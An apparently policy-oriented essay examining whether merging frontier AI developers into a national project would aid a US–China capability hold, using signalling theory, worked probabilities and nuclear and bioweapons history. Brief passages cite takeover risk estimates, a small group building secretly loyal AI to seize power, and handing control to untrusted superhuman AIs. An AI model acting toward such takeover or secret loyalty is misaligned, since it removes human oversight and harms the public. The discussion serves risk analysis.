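China has not merged its frontier developers, and most of the evidence suggests they compete fiercely. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the registry of public AI services, up to November 2025. Private companies consistently led the development and use of models. State-owned companies and research institutes were becoming more active, but mostly built infrastructure and specialised tools.

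Local governments also compete. Five provinces account for over 80% of the models, and cities pay companies to register there. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments backing their own favourites, often against Beijing's priorities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese authorities created an average of 238 government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, spread widely across the country.

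The registry leaves out military research and models that companies use only internally, so a secret national project would not appear in it. Because of this serious gap, ownership records and recent product launches are useful.

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the owners of five leading Chinese start-ups. Liang Wenfeng held 81.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese company in August, and Yang Zhilin held 51.8% of Moonshot's. Tencent had invested in all five while building competing models. The state also held stakes but was rarely the dominant owner. Eighteen government bodies together held 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company, always through other funds. A national AI fund owned only 0.28% of DeepSeek but was reportedly the only outside investor with a vote. DeepSeek has since reportedly raised another $15 billion, so its ownership figures are probably out of date.

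Tech Buzz China found that two of the 12 laboratories it tracks had left the frontier: 01.AI moved closer to Alibaba, and Baichuan turned to healthcare. But Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three big companies from elsewhere in the technology industry have started building their own models. MiniMax released a new model, M4, in early December 2026, and its founder said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). If the Chinese government pooled the country's chips for one project, it would probably not let MiniMax use the remaining chips to train a rival model.

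Some evidence suggests closer central control of AI in China. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority within an increasingly centralised planning system. Asia Society calls DeepSeek a partly state-owned national champion. Zhang (2026), in *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, argues that the state invested in DeepSeek to coordinate its work with Chinese chipmakers and the rest of the supply chain, not simply to back one winner. This coordination makes Chinese companies easier to direct without putting them under one organisation.

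Beijing can stop a company from doing something specific. In 2020 it cancelled the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in April 2026 it made Meta undo its purchase of the AI company Manus. These cases suggest that it could also order a training run to stop. But price wars have continued despite an official campaign against them, which suggests that Beijing might struggle to find a run that a company and its provincial backers wanted to hide.

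The Cairo Review lists conditions under which Beijing might take over China's AI developers, including a crisis over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, a vital company that resists guidance, and evidence that an American developer had crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, officials would probably begin with stricter licences and control over chips.

A takeover would not guarantee a single party to the deal either. The Soviet Union owned all its rocket design bureaus, yet in 1964 its leaders gave the moon landing to Sergei Korolev's bureau and a flight around the moon to Vladimir Chelomei's. The bureaus competed for money, and neither got a cosmonaut to the moon. A merged Chinese project could be similarly divided if Hangzhou kept backing DeepSeek's team and Shanghai kept backing MiniMax's.

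## What a rival infers from a national project

Premise 6 is that consolidation does not destroy the other side's willingness to agree. Suppose the American government merged its frontier developers and announced that it did so to make a capability hold possible. Officials in Beijing would see the merger but could not see whether this was the real motive, since a government that wanted to win the race might well give the same explanation.

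### Which acts reveal intentions

A signal is an act from which observers learn something they can't see directly, such as what a government intends. It works only if a government with different intentions would have to give up too much to do the same. A government gives up almost nothing by promising restraint, so one that plans to race can make that promise too. A government that destroys missiles in front of foreign inspectors, as the superpowers did under the INF Treaty, gives up little if it has no plans for them but a great deal if it does.

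Consolidation is a poor signal of whether a government means to race or stop, because it helps with both. It pools the country's best engineers and chips for a race, and it also gives a single office the power to halt every large training run. Either government would face the same lawsuits and angry investors, so its willingness to face them doesn't reveal its intent. If anything, a government that means to race has the stronger reason to merge its companies, since one that only wants to stop them could license them instead.

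Even a government with peaceful motives can frighten a rival, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. An American project with enough chips and talent to do alignment research quickly would likewise have most of what it needed to build superintelligence before China.

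Jervis thinks two conditions ease this dilemma. The first is that defending is easier than attacking, so a state can wait to see what its rival does. The second, which he thinks comes close to abolishing the dilemma, is that each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Peaceful states can then recognise each other and get a warning when another state starts building offensive weapons. In the naval agreements of 1922, the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands but refused to discuss the defences of Hawaii, because those posed no threat to Japan.

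Frontier AI meets neither condition well. Waiting is dangerous if a lead of a few months could be decisive. The same data centre can also run thousands of copies of a permitted model on alignment research one week and train a forbidden successor the next.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), which presents the Manhattan Trap argument to a wider audience, is more optimistic. It argues that intelligence agencies could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from normal AI development, partly by tracking electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. Those clues would probably reveal a very large project, but AI companies already build enormous data centres for commercial use, so size alone would not show what the project was for.

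### How far a merger might change a rival's mind

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the United States intends to race. They also think a racing government would merge its AI developers with probability 0.8, and a restrained one with probability 0.3. They then see the United States merge its developers.

In 100 such situations, 50 governments would be racing and 40 of those would merge. The other 50 would be restrained and 15 of those would merge. So 40 of the 55 mergers would come from racing governments, and the officials should now think it about 73% likely that the United States is racing:

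P(racing | merger) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

By the same reasoning, a decision to leave the companies separate would lower their belief to about 22%.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.3. If the officials thought both kinds of government equally likely to merge, a merger would leave their belief at 50%. That could happen if both countries came to see consolidation as a normal first step towards a hold. So far, though, most American calls for a national project have been about getting ahead.

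Chinese officials can learn more from what the United States does alongside a merger than from the merger itself. Suppose it lets Chinese inspectors examine the project's data centres and training records whenever they ask. A racing government that had merged its developers might do this with probability 0.1, perhaps hoping to hide a second project elsewhere. A restrained one might do it with a probability of only 0.7, because it would still worry about the inspectors stealing secrets. The table shows the probability of racing that the officials should infer in each case.

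| Before the merger | After the merger alone | If the project admits inspectors | If the project refuses inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 9% | 67% |
| 50% | 73% | 28% | 89% |
| 80% | 91% | 60% | 97% |

In every row, admitting inspectors reduces the officials' alarm by more than the merger raised it. Refusing them adds to the alarm, because the officials know that a restrained government would probably have agreed. But in the bottom row, officials who start out 80% sure of a race still think one more likely than not after the inspectors arrive, and they might need years of clean inspections to change their minds.

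These beliefs affect whether China would hold back. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a government should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. In the middle row, a merger alone leaves China 27% confident, which is enough. In the other version of that game, mutual restraint is worth less and the threshold is 50%, so the merger alone gives China a reason to race when the choice was previously borderline. Admitting inspectors raises China's confidence to 72%, which is enough under either set of payoffs.

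To reassure China, the inspections must be ones that a racing government would probably refuse. If American officials offered only a guided tour of one building, the chance that a racing government would agree might be 60% instead of 10%. China would then put the probability that America is racing at about 70%, hardly lower than after the merger alone.

### The silence of American physicists

During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover the spontaneous fission of uranium, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

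American physicists began withholding their papers in 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed, mainly to keep the results from Germany, but this alerted a scientist in another country.

It is much less clear that Flerov's letter changed Soviet policy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it. Moscow also had better evidence. In October 1941 a Soviet spy in Britain had passed on the MAUD report, in which British scientists had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible.

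Even that report produced no immediate action. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. More intelligence arrived, including reports of German work on a bomb, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also attribute the Kremlin's interest mainly to intelligence reports.

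The Soviet project stayed small for three years. Kurchatov, its scientific director, complained to Beria in 1944 that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin made it a crash programme only in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. An expert had quickly inferred the American project from its secrecy, but his government needed much stronger evidence, and a demonstration, before it made the bomb a priority. A Chinese government that already regards AI as important, and is not defending its capital from an invasion, might react faster.

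If American developers stopped releasing more capable models under a capability hold, Chinese experts could conclude either that the United States had stopped developing them or that its work had become secret, an ambiguity Flerov didn't face. A merger at the same time would make secrecy more plausible. The project could reduce the suspicion by continuing to publish alignment research and sell models at the permitted level, but a government that was still racing could do the same.

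### Calls for a Manhattan Project

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. If a government used those words, they would be better evidence that it intended to race than a merger would be, because a government that wanted a hold would be unlikely to choose them. But the Commission only advises Congress, so its words are weaker evidence of what the government intends.

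The Commission's members did not have a full merger in mind either. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He was clearer about the project's purpose. He thought it critical for the United States to reach AGI first, and said Americans should assume that China might at any time prove more advanced than they expected.

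The comparison soon spread to the government. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. As American officials use the phrase more often, a foreign analyst can learn less from any one use of it, because it may describe a plan to beat China to superintelligence or just a large research budget.

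Chinese official statements about the Commission's recommendation are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the experience of Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's wording made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

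This is a single remark, but the mechanism is plausible. A hold needs supporters inside the Chinese system, and their opponents can use talk of an American race against them.

Americans have misread China in a similar way. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has still made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

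### How Chinese analysts read the Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The practical instructions are less dramatic. The Energy Department must build a computing platform on which scientists can train AI on federal data and use it in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Trump gave it 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. He also told officials to look for ways to collaborate with other countries. He did not merge any AI companies. Scientific American pointed out that he set no defined budget, amid massive cuts to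 federal research.

A wary reader could still find a military purpose in the Genesis Mission. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) linked the mission to the American nuclear stockpile and to "defense-ready" materials. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* describes the administration's aim as restoring American technological leadership against China.

Chinese analysts disagreed about how seriously to take the Genesis Mission. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close links to China's Ministry of State Security. In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), he thought the mission was clearly aimed at China, although the order names no country. But he dismissed the comparison to the Manhattan Project as little more than a political rallying point. He expected three problems to hold the mission back: cuts to research funding, a strained power grid, and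 the difficulty of getting agencies, universities and technology companies to share data.

Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai described Trump's AI mission in *National Mobilization for the AI Era* as a nationwide mobilisation like the Apollo and Manhattan projects. Zhang (2025) rejected the comparison in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* and took the mission as a sign of weakness. He argued that the American government owned its project and controlled the patents in the 1940s, whereas now it was buying services from technology companies like any other customer.

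Li and Zhang both focused on the money and powers behind the name, much as signalling theory would predict. Such readers would find a merger of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind much harder to dismiss, because the government would then own or command what Zhang said it was only renting.

Chinese officials seem to have said little about Genesis. The English transcript of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing two days after the order, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2025* (2025), does not mention Genesis. One briefing is very weak evidence, since the spokeswoman mostly answers reporters' questions.

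The ministry was far more direct about Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. Mao Ning said the system had a "strong offensive nature" and could start an arms race in space, according to Global Times. Air University's *PRC Response to Golden Dome* (2025) quotes a Chinese defence spokesman criticising the plan as early as February 2025.

The ministry also reacted sharply to a report that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search Chinese power grids for weaknesses. Mao called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). Her comments on AI in general have been milder. In June she said that AI should not slide into confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

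These few statements fit Jervis's account, because the ministry objected most to projects it could identify as weapons. But a government may keep its real assessment private, especially if it is building something similar.

China launched an AI system for scientific research on its national supercomputing network a month after Trump's order. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a story from the South China Morning Post, presents it as a rival to Genesis. The Chinese experts it quotes talk about better tools for scientists and do not mention America. The network dates from 2023, so China cannot have built it in response to the order. The article also describes Genesis as Washington's answer to a Chinese AI plan of August 2025. Readers in each country could easily conclude that the other started the race.

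This is thin evidence for how China would view a national project. It consists of remarks by a few commentators and some press statements, none of which concerned a merger of frontier developers. Chinese intelligence agencies' assessments for Xi would be far more informative, but they are secret.

### Whether a national project is easier to check

A government that doubts its rival's motives might still accept a deal if it could check what the rival was doing. Consolidation makes this easier in some ways, because inspectors would deal with one organisation, one set of training records and one head responsible for them. If the rival also moved all its large training runs to a few declared sites, any large run elsewhere would be a breach, whatever its purpose, and chip tracking would help inspectors find it.

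Merging a country's AI companies into one secret national project could remove much of what outsiders now learn without inspectors, because the project would have no customers or investors to inform. Companies release models to win customers, and foreign researchers can then test those models. American officials can download many of the best Chinese models and run them on their own computers. Companies also advertise jobs, publish research and tell investors how much they spend. Competitors report each other's problems too, as Amazon is said to have done with Fable 5. These sources don't reveal everything, since a company can keep its best model for internal use, but they make a large lead harder to hide.

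Secrecy laws would also discourage whistleblowers. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 200 people who understand what they are doing, and each has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the threat of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one talks falls to about 18%.

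The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how low the chance of exposure can be. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat secretly developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. It employed perhaps 30,000 people at its height, many of whom knew only their own part of the work.

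Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His was the one revealing defection in about 15 years. If each person on the forbidden training run were as unlikely to talk as each Biopreparat employee was, the chance of exposure in any year would be well under 1%.

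An American project would almost certainly leak more than Biopreparat did. The Soviet Union had no free press and severely restricted its scientists' travel, so consolidation was only one reason that Biopreparat stayed secret. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no routine inspections. Biopreparat therefore suggests that a secretive state can hide a national project when a treaty provides no inspectors, but it is weaker evidence that such a state could hide one from inspectors.

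Later events suggest that access alone would not have been enough. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept them out of some areas and gave unconvincing explanations for equipment that could make either medicines or weapons. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they could not prove it, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992. AI inspectors would have a similar problem with chips that can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. They would need records of what the chips had done and a way to tell whether someone had altered the records.

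Monitoring from a distance is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States knew very little about the Soviet programme in the late 1940s. It detected the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, because it had set up a long-range detection system just in time. A training run produces no radioactive cloud for such a system to detect. Holloway adds that before the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, in 1953, American officials had no information about Soviet work on such a weapon and assumed that Soviet scientists were pursuing it as hard as they could.

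Spies could fill some of the gap, as they did for Stalin, but their reports may not be believed, as when Beria was suspicious of the MAUD report. A report that a rival is keeping its promise would be even easier to doubt, because a rival that was cheating would want the other side to receive the same report. Inspectors would therefore need to choose which records to open and which engineers to interview, and to hold those interviews without the project's managers in the room.

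## Whether consolidation hardens the rivalry

A merger could also change what the merging country wants. Even if Chinese officials trusted American motives, a hold would need an American government willing to stop. After a merger, the United States would have a large organisation whose staff, budget and public purpose depended on improving AI. It might also have a longer lead over China, which could make stopping safer or winning more tempting.

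### What a longer lead is worth

Davidson and Hadshar argue in an analysis for Forethought (December 2024, updated March 2025) that how hard the United States races depends mainly on the size of its lead. A country far ahead can slow down without being overtaken, so speeding up now can mean less racing later. A merger might speed up development by pooling the chips of every Western developer.

Suppose American developers are 18 months of work away from a dangerous level of capability, Chinese developers are 24 months away, and a merger would make American development 50% faster. The United States plans to stop just short of the dangerous level and use its whole lead for alignment research. With the models it would have by then, one month of research would be worth five months with today's models.

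| What happens | US arrives after | China arrives after | American lead | Alignment research, in months at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months | 48 |
| Only the US merges | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 72 |
| Both merge, and China speeds up by a third | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months | 42 |
| Both merge, and China speeds up by half | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months | 32 |
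| Both merge, China speeds up by a third, and bureaucracy cancels the American gain | 18 months | 18 months | None | 18 |

If the United States merges its projects and China does not, the American lead doubles. China still arrives after 24 months, so researchers have no more time in total, but they have the best permitted models for 12 of those months instead of six.

If China also merges its projects and speeds up by a third, the American lead returns to six months. But both countries then reach advanced AI six months earlier, so alignment researchers have six fewer months to work.

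On these numbers an American merger is still a reasonable gamble, because it produces more research on average unless the chance that China speeds up by a third is above 80%. But that result depends on the invented factor of five. If later models were no better at alignment research than today's, a merger could only lose time.

The top row also makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because it assumes that all American companies stop together. If the leading American company is two months ahead of the second, it can wait only two months before the second catches up. The same limit applies to Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company uses up its own lead. Either a merger or a law that stopped every company at the same level would remove this limit.

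### Why the lead might shrink or go unused

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that merging the American projects would lengthen the US lead by much. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, possibly faster and more efficiently than the United States. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

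Theft could also erase a lead. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but it would be a more attractive target, and China might attack it harder and sooner. If a theft erased the whole lead, a 12-month lead with a 50% chance of theft would be no longer on average than a secure six-month one.

The objection that matters most for a hold is political. If the government justifies the merger as necessary to beat China, its leaders may find it harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. They would have to tell voters that they had disrupted a whole industry to get ahead and now intended to wait.

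In the example above, suppose there is a 50% chance that separate companies, under a law that applies to all of them, would use their six-month lead for alignment. They then produce 33 months' worth of research on average. A national project with a 12-month lead does better if its own chance of pausing is above 35%. If China has merged too and cut the lead to six months, the project does better only if its chance of pausing is above 70%, which is higher than the companies' 50%.

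A merger would lose some benefits of competition between companies. Competing companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Davidson and Hadshar think that these incentives partly offset the pressure to cut corners, and that regulation could feasibly deal with much of the rest.

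Their tentative verdict against merging rests partly on a guess that it would intensify the race with China, but mainly on the concentration of power:

- No competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose abuses.
- People outside the project would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because nobody would be competing to sell it to them.
- The project would be closer to the government. There is only one president, who can be much more involved in one project than in several.
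- A small group could more easily build AI that was secretly loyal to it and use that AI to seize power.

A law could require the project to share its models and accept outside checks, but Davidson and Hadshar ask what would make it comply once it was very powerful. A company shares its models because it would otherwise lose customers, but a government that was required to share only by its own rules could change those rules.

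This is a case against merging in general, and it doesn't show that two countries that had each merged their projects would fail to agree on a hold. Its strength also depends on how likely AI takeover is. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, while Greenblatt puts the takeover risk at about 45% if nobody slows down much. Someone who accepted the higher figure might tolerate more concentrated power in return for a better chance of stopping, if a merger provided one.

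Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that China might not have enough computing power to respond effectively. This seems more plausible for the next year or two than for the long run. American companies spend far more on chips than Chinese companies do, and a merger can't create chips, but it could give the best Chinese team many more than it has now.

### A race without a good exit

In 2025 Marsh sorted the possible approaches into Plans A to D, much as Greenblatt did but with more attention to who is in charge. Plan A is again an international deal. Plans C and D again leave the race to companies, though under Plan C at least one leading company gathers as much computing power as it can to buy time for alignment. Under Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year without a strong agreement. It then uses the best AI it can control for alignment research and sabotages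 projects that refuse to cooperate.

A national project formed before any deal would be a version of Plan B. People who want consolidation as a step toward a hold are therefore proposing to go through Plan B to reach Plan A. Marsh thinks Plan B is much safer than Plan C or D, but that takeover, by AI or by people, would be about half as likely under Plan A as under Plan B.

His main worry about Plan B is how the race would end. The United States might build AI strong enough to impose its will on China while keeping that AI under control. Or the United States might hand control to superhuman AIs before knowing whether to trust them, because that could make winning much easier. China might anticipate either outcome and escalate. Or the two countries might make a deal after all.

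Only a deal would produce a hold, and Marsh expects a late deal to be harder than an early one. By then, two hostile countries would have spent years making chips, so inspectors would have more to find. Each government would also know less about the other, and the stakes would be higher. He therefore wants the United States to start a register of AI chips now and develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

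Much of this is an argument against delay rather than against merging. Chips would pile up under Plans C and D too, and Marsh doubts that the danger of war is much lower when companies run the race. A national project does add secrecy, because leaders can more easily claim that strategy requires them to keep the best models to themselves and that openness would slow the country down.

Researchers at MIRI describe a similar path, which they call the "US National Project", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In this scenario, the American government takes increasingly direct control of AI development at home and tries to stop other countries from advancing. It might merge all the developers or back one of them. It aims for a military advantage large enough to control AI development everywhere.

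The researchers expect the national project to alarm other countries and perhaps push China into an arms race. They compare it with a light-touch approach, close to the present one, and with an internationally agreed halt.

| Risk | Light touch | US National Project | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High | Low |
| Misuse, for example by terrorists | High | Low | Low |
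| War between great powers | Medium | High | Low |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not based on a calculation. The researchers think a merger into a national project would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but increase the danger from governments. They think it would do nothing about loss of control, which is the main reason for wanting a hold.

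The researchers accept that having fewer developers might make a later halt simpler. A project that recognised its strategy was too dangerous could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt worldwide. But somebody inside would have to notice the danger and have the authority to act on it, and the project's leaders might have to give up power. The researchers list these as open questions.

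### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project is a useful test of whether a national project stops when its original reason disappears. Its scientists had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured documents in Strasbourg that its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, as Quinn (2014) reports in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Manhattan Project continued and tested its first bomb eight months later.

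The Manhattan Project continued at full speed even when no enemy was competing with it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the Secretary of War in April 1945 that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan had no prospect of developing one. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) gives spending of $1.49 billion by the end of March and an expected total of $2.84 billion by June 1946 if the war lasted that long, so nearly half the planned spending was still to come. Groves also wanted continuous research after the war to keep the American lead.

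Groves had discussed the effect of Germany's defeat with the undersecretary of war in March. According to Groves's own record, quoted in Byers (2002), *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, they agreed that it would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also said that backing away from using the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

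Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, did leave. He had joined only because he feared a German bomb. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

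*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying. Most often they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Secrecy made Rotblat's departure less likely to influence anyone. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Today's AI researchers can usually resign in public, but a researcher who resigned from a classified AI project might face similar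 restrictions.

In *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders, 1988), the historian Roger Anders wrote that the Manhattan Project had "tremendous bureaucratic momentum" by late 1944. In a memoir excerpted by Isegoria (2025), Groves later described President Truman's part in the decision to use the bomb as "one of noninterference". On Groves's account, the plan was so far advanced that it would proceed unless Truman interrupted it.

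Momentum is only part of the explanation, because the United States was still at war with Japan. American planners had considered Japanese targets long before Germany dropped out. Byers cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting whose participants favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because they thought Japanese scientists would be less able than German ones to learn from a bomb that failed to explode.

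Groves went further in his memorandum and claimed that the target had always been Japan. That oversimplifies the history. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, he later said that Roosevelt had been willing to use the bomb on Germany in December 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a first-strike weapon.

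The Manhattan Project slowed after the war. Groves had expected a new bomb about every ten days from late August 1945, or roughly 30 by the following summer, but the United States had only about nine in mid-1946. Many scientists had returned to their universities, and the project had shut down one of its three plutonium reactors to keep it from wearing out. But the project continued, and it tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946.

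For AI, the most worrying part of this history is how easily the project continued after the race ended. An American AI project might begin as an answer to China and then become valuable for cyber defence, economic growth or military planning. Even if inspectors proved that China had stopped, officials could still have several reasons to carry on. One important difference is that nobody was offering the United States anything in return for stopping in 1945, whereas under a hold China would stop too.

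### Whether a government can stop more easily than companies

Advocates of consolidation reasonably reply that a government can cancel its own project, while a company that stops alone loses its customers to competitors. Governments have ended large programmes while rivals continued. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile without waiting for a treaty. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, although the Soviet Union and a British-French partnership were already flying theirs.

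Neither programme seemed vital to national power. American officials thought biological weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones, and the airliner was expensive and noisy. A government that believed AI might determine which country dominates the century would be much slower to give it up.

The Apollo programme is a closer comparison, because the United States started it to beat a rival. But NASA cancelled the last three planned moon landings in 1970, after the United States had won the race, whereas a hold requires a government to stop before anyone has won.

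Cancellation can also be temporary. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but the Air Force kept testing the prototypes, and the project still had suppliers and supporters all over the country. President Reagan revived it four years later, and the Air Force bought 100 of them. A national AI project that stopped training but kept its staff and chips would be similarly easy to restart. That matters less if good inspectors monitor the hold, because they would see a restart, but China would have to account for that risk when deciding whether to sign.

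Advocates can also say that a government has no commercial stake in faster progress. This is a real advantage over companies with shareholders. Four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is about 2% of American GDP. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about half a percent in their peak years. The companies' investors would lose a great deal if progress stopped for several years.

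But removing the profit motive didn't make the Manhattan Project easier to stop. The chemical company du Pont built and ran the project's plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar. Groves had no money at stake either, but he still worried about the reputations of those who had approved the work. The head of a national AI project would also have a reputation to protect, along with a budget and probably a place in the president's inner circle.

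Many proposed projects would keep a commercial stake. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would include AI companies and cloud providers. Davidson and Hadshar suggest letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, which would give all of those companies a reason to lobby for better models. A project with no commercial stake would have to be owned by the government and closed to private sellers, and this kind of project would also concentrate power the most.

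A national project would lack one limit on spending that private companies face. Investors can refuse to fund a company's next training run if they stop expecting a profit, just as they have stopped funding many other technology companies. A government that sees AI as a matter of survival can keep funding it through taxes and borrowing, however much money the project loses.

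## Preventive action against a national project

A rival might try to stop a national project by force if the project's own government would find it hard to stop. Preventive action is sabotage or attack meant to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from pre-emption, which is a response to an attack that seems about to happen. China could take preventive action against an American project without expecting an American attack. Its leaders would only have to believe that China would soon be much weaker and that the United States would take advantage of that weakness.

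### Why a promise might not prevent an attack

In the bargaining model of war, two well-informed countries can avoid fighting if they trust each other's promises. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a commitment problem that may make this trust impossible. A country that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise about what it will demand once it is strong, because nobody could force it to keep its word. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

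Suppose the United States has merged its AI developers into one project, and everyone expects it to make a breakthrough next year that transforms American military power. Whatever the United States and China dispute is worth 1 a year. Each country values a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain now, so holding all of it forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. China has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 10% chance after the breakthrough. The winner would take everything in dispute, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 2.

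If China attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If it waits, a war next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so it would have to give in to any demand. In Fearon's set-up the rising country makes the demands, so the United States could then take everything. The most the United States can offer China for keeping the peace is the whole of this year's stake, worth 1. It could also promise a share of later years, but after the breakthrough it would have no reason to keep that promise. China therefore attacks, because it expects 3 from war now and at most 1 from peace.

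Both countries lose by going to war. War is worth only 3 to each, while a settlement that gave China 0.4 every year would be worth 4 to China and 6 to the United States.

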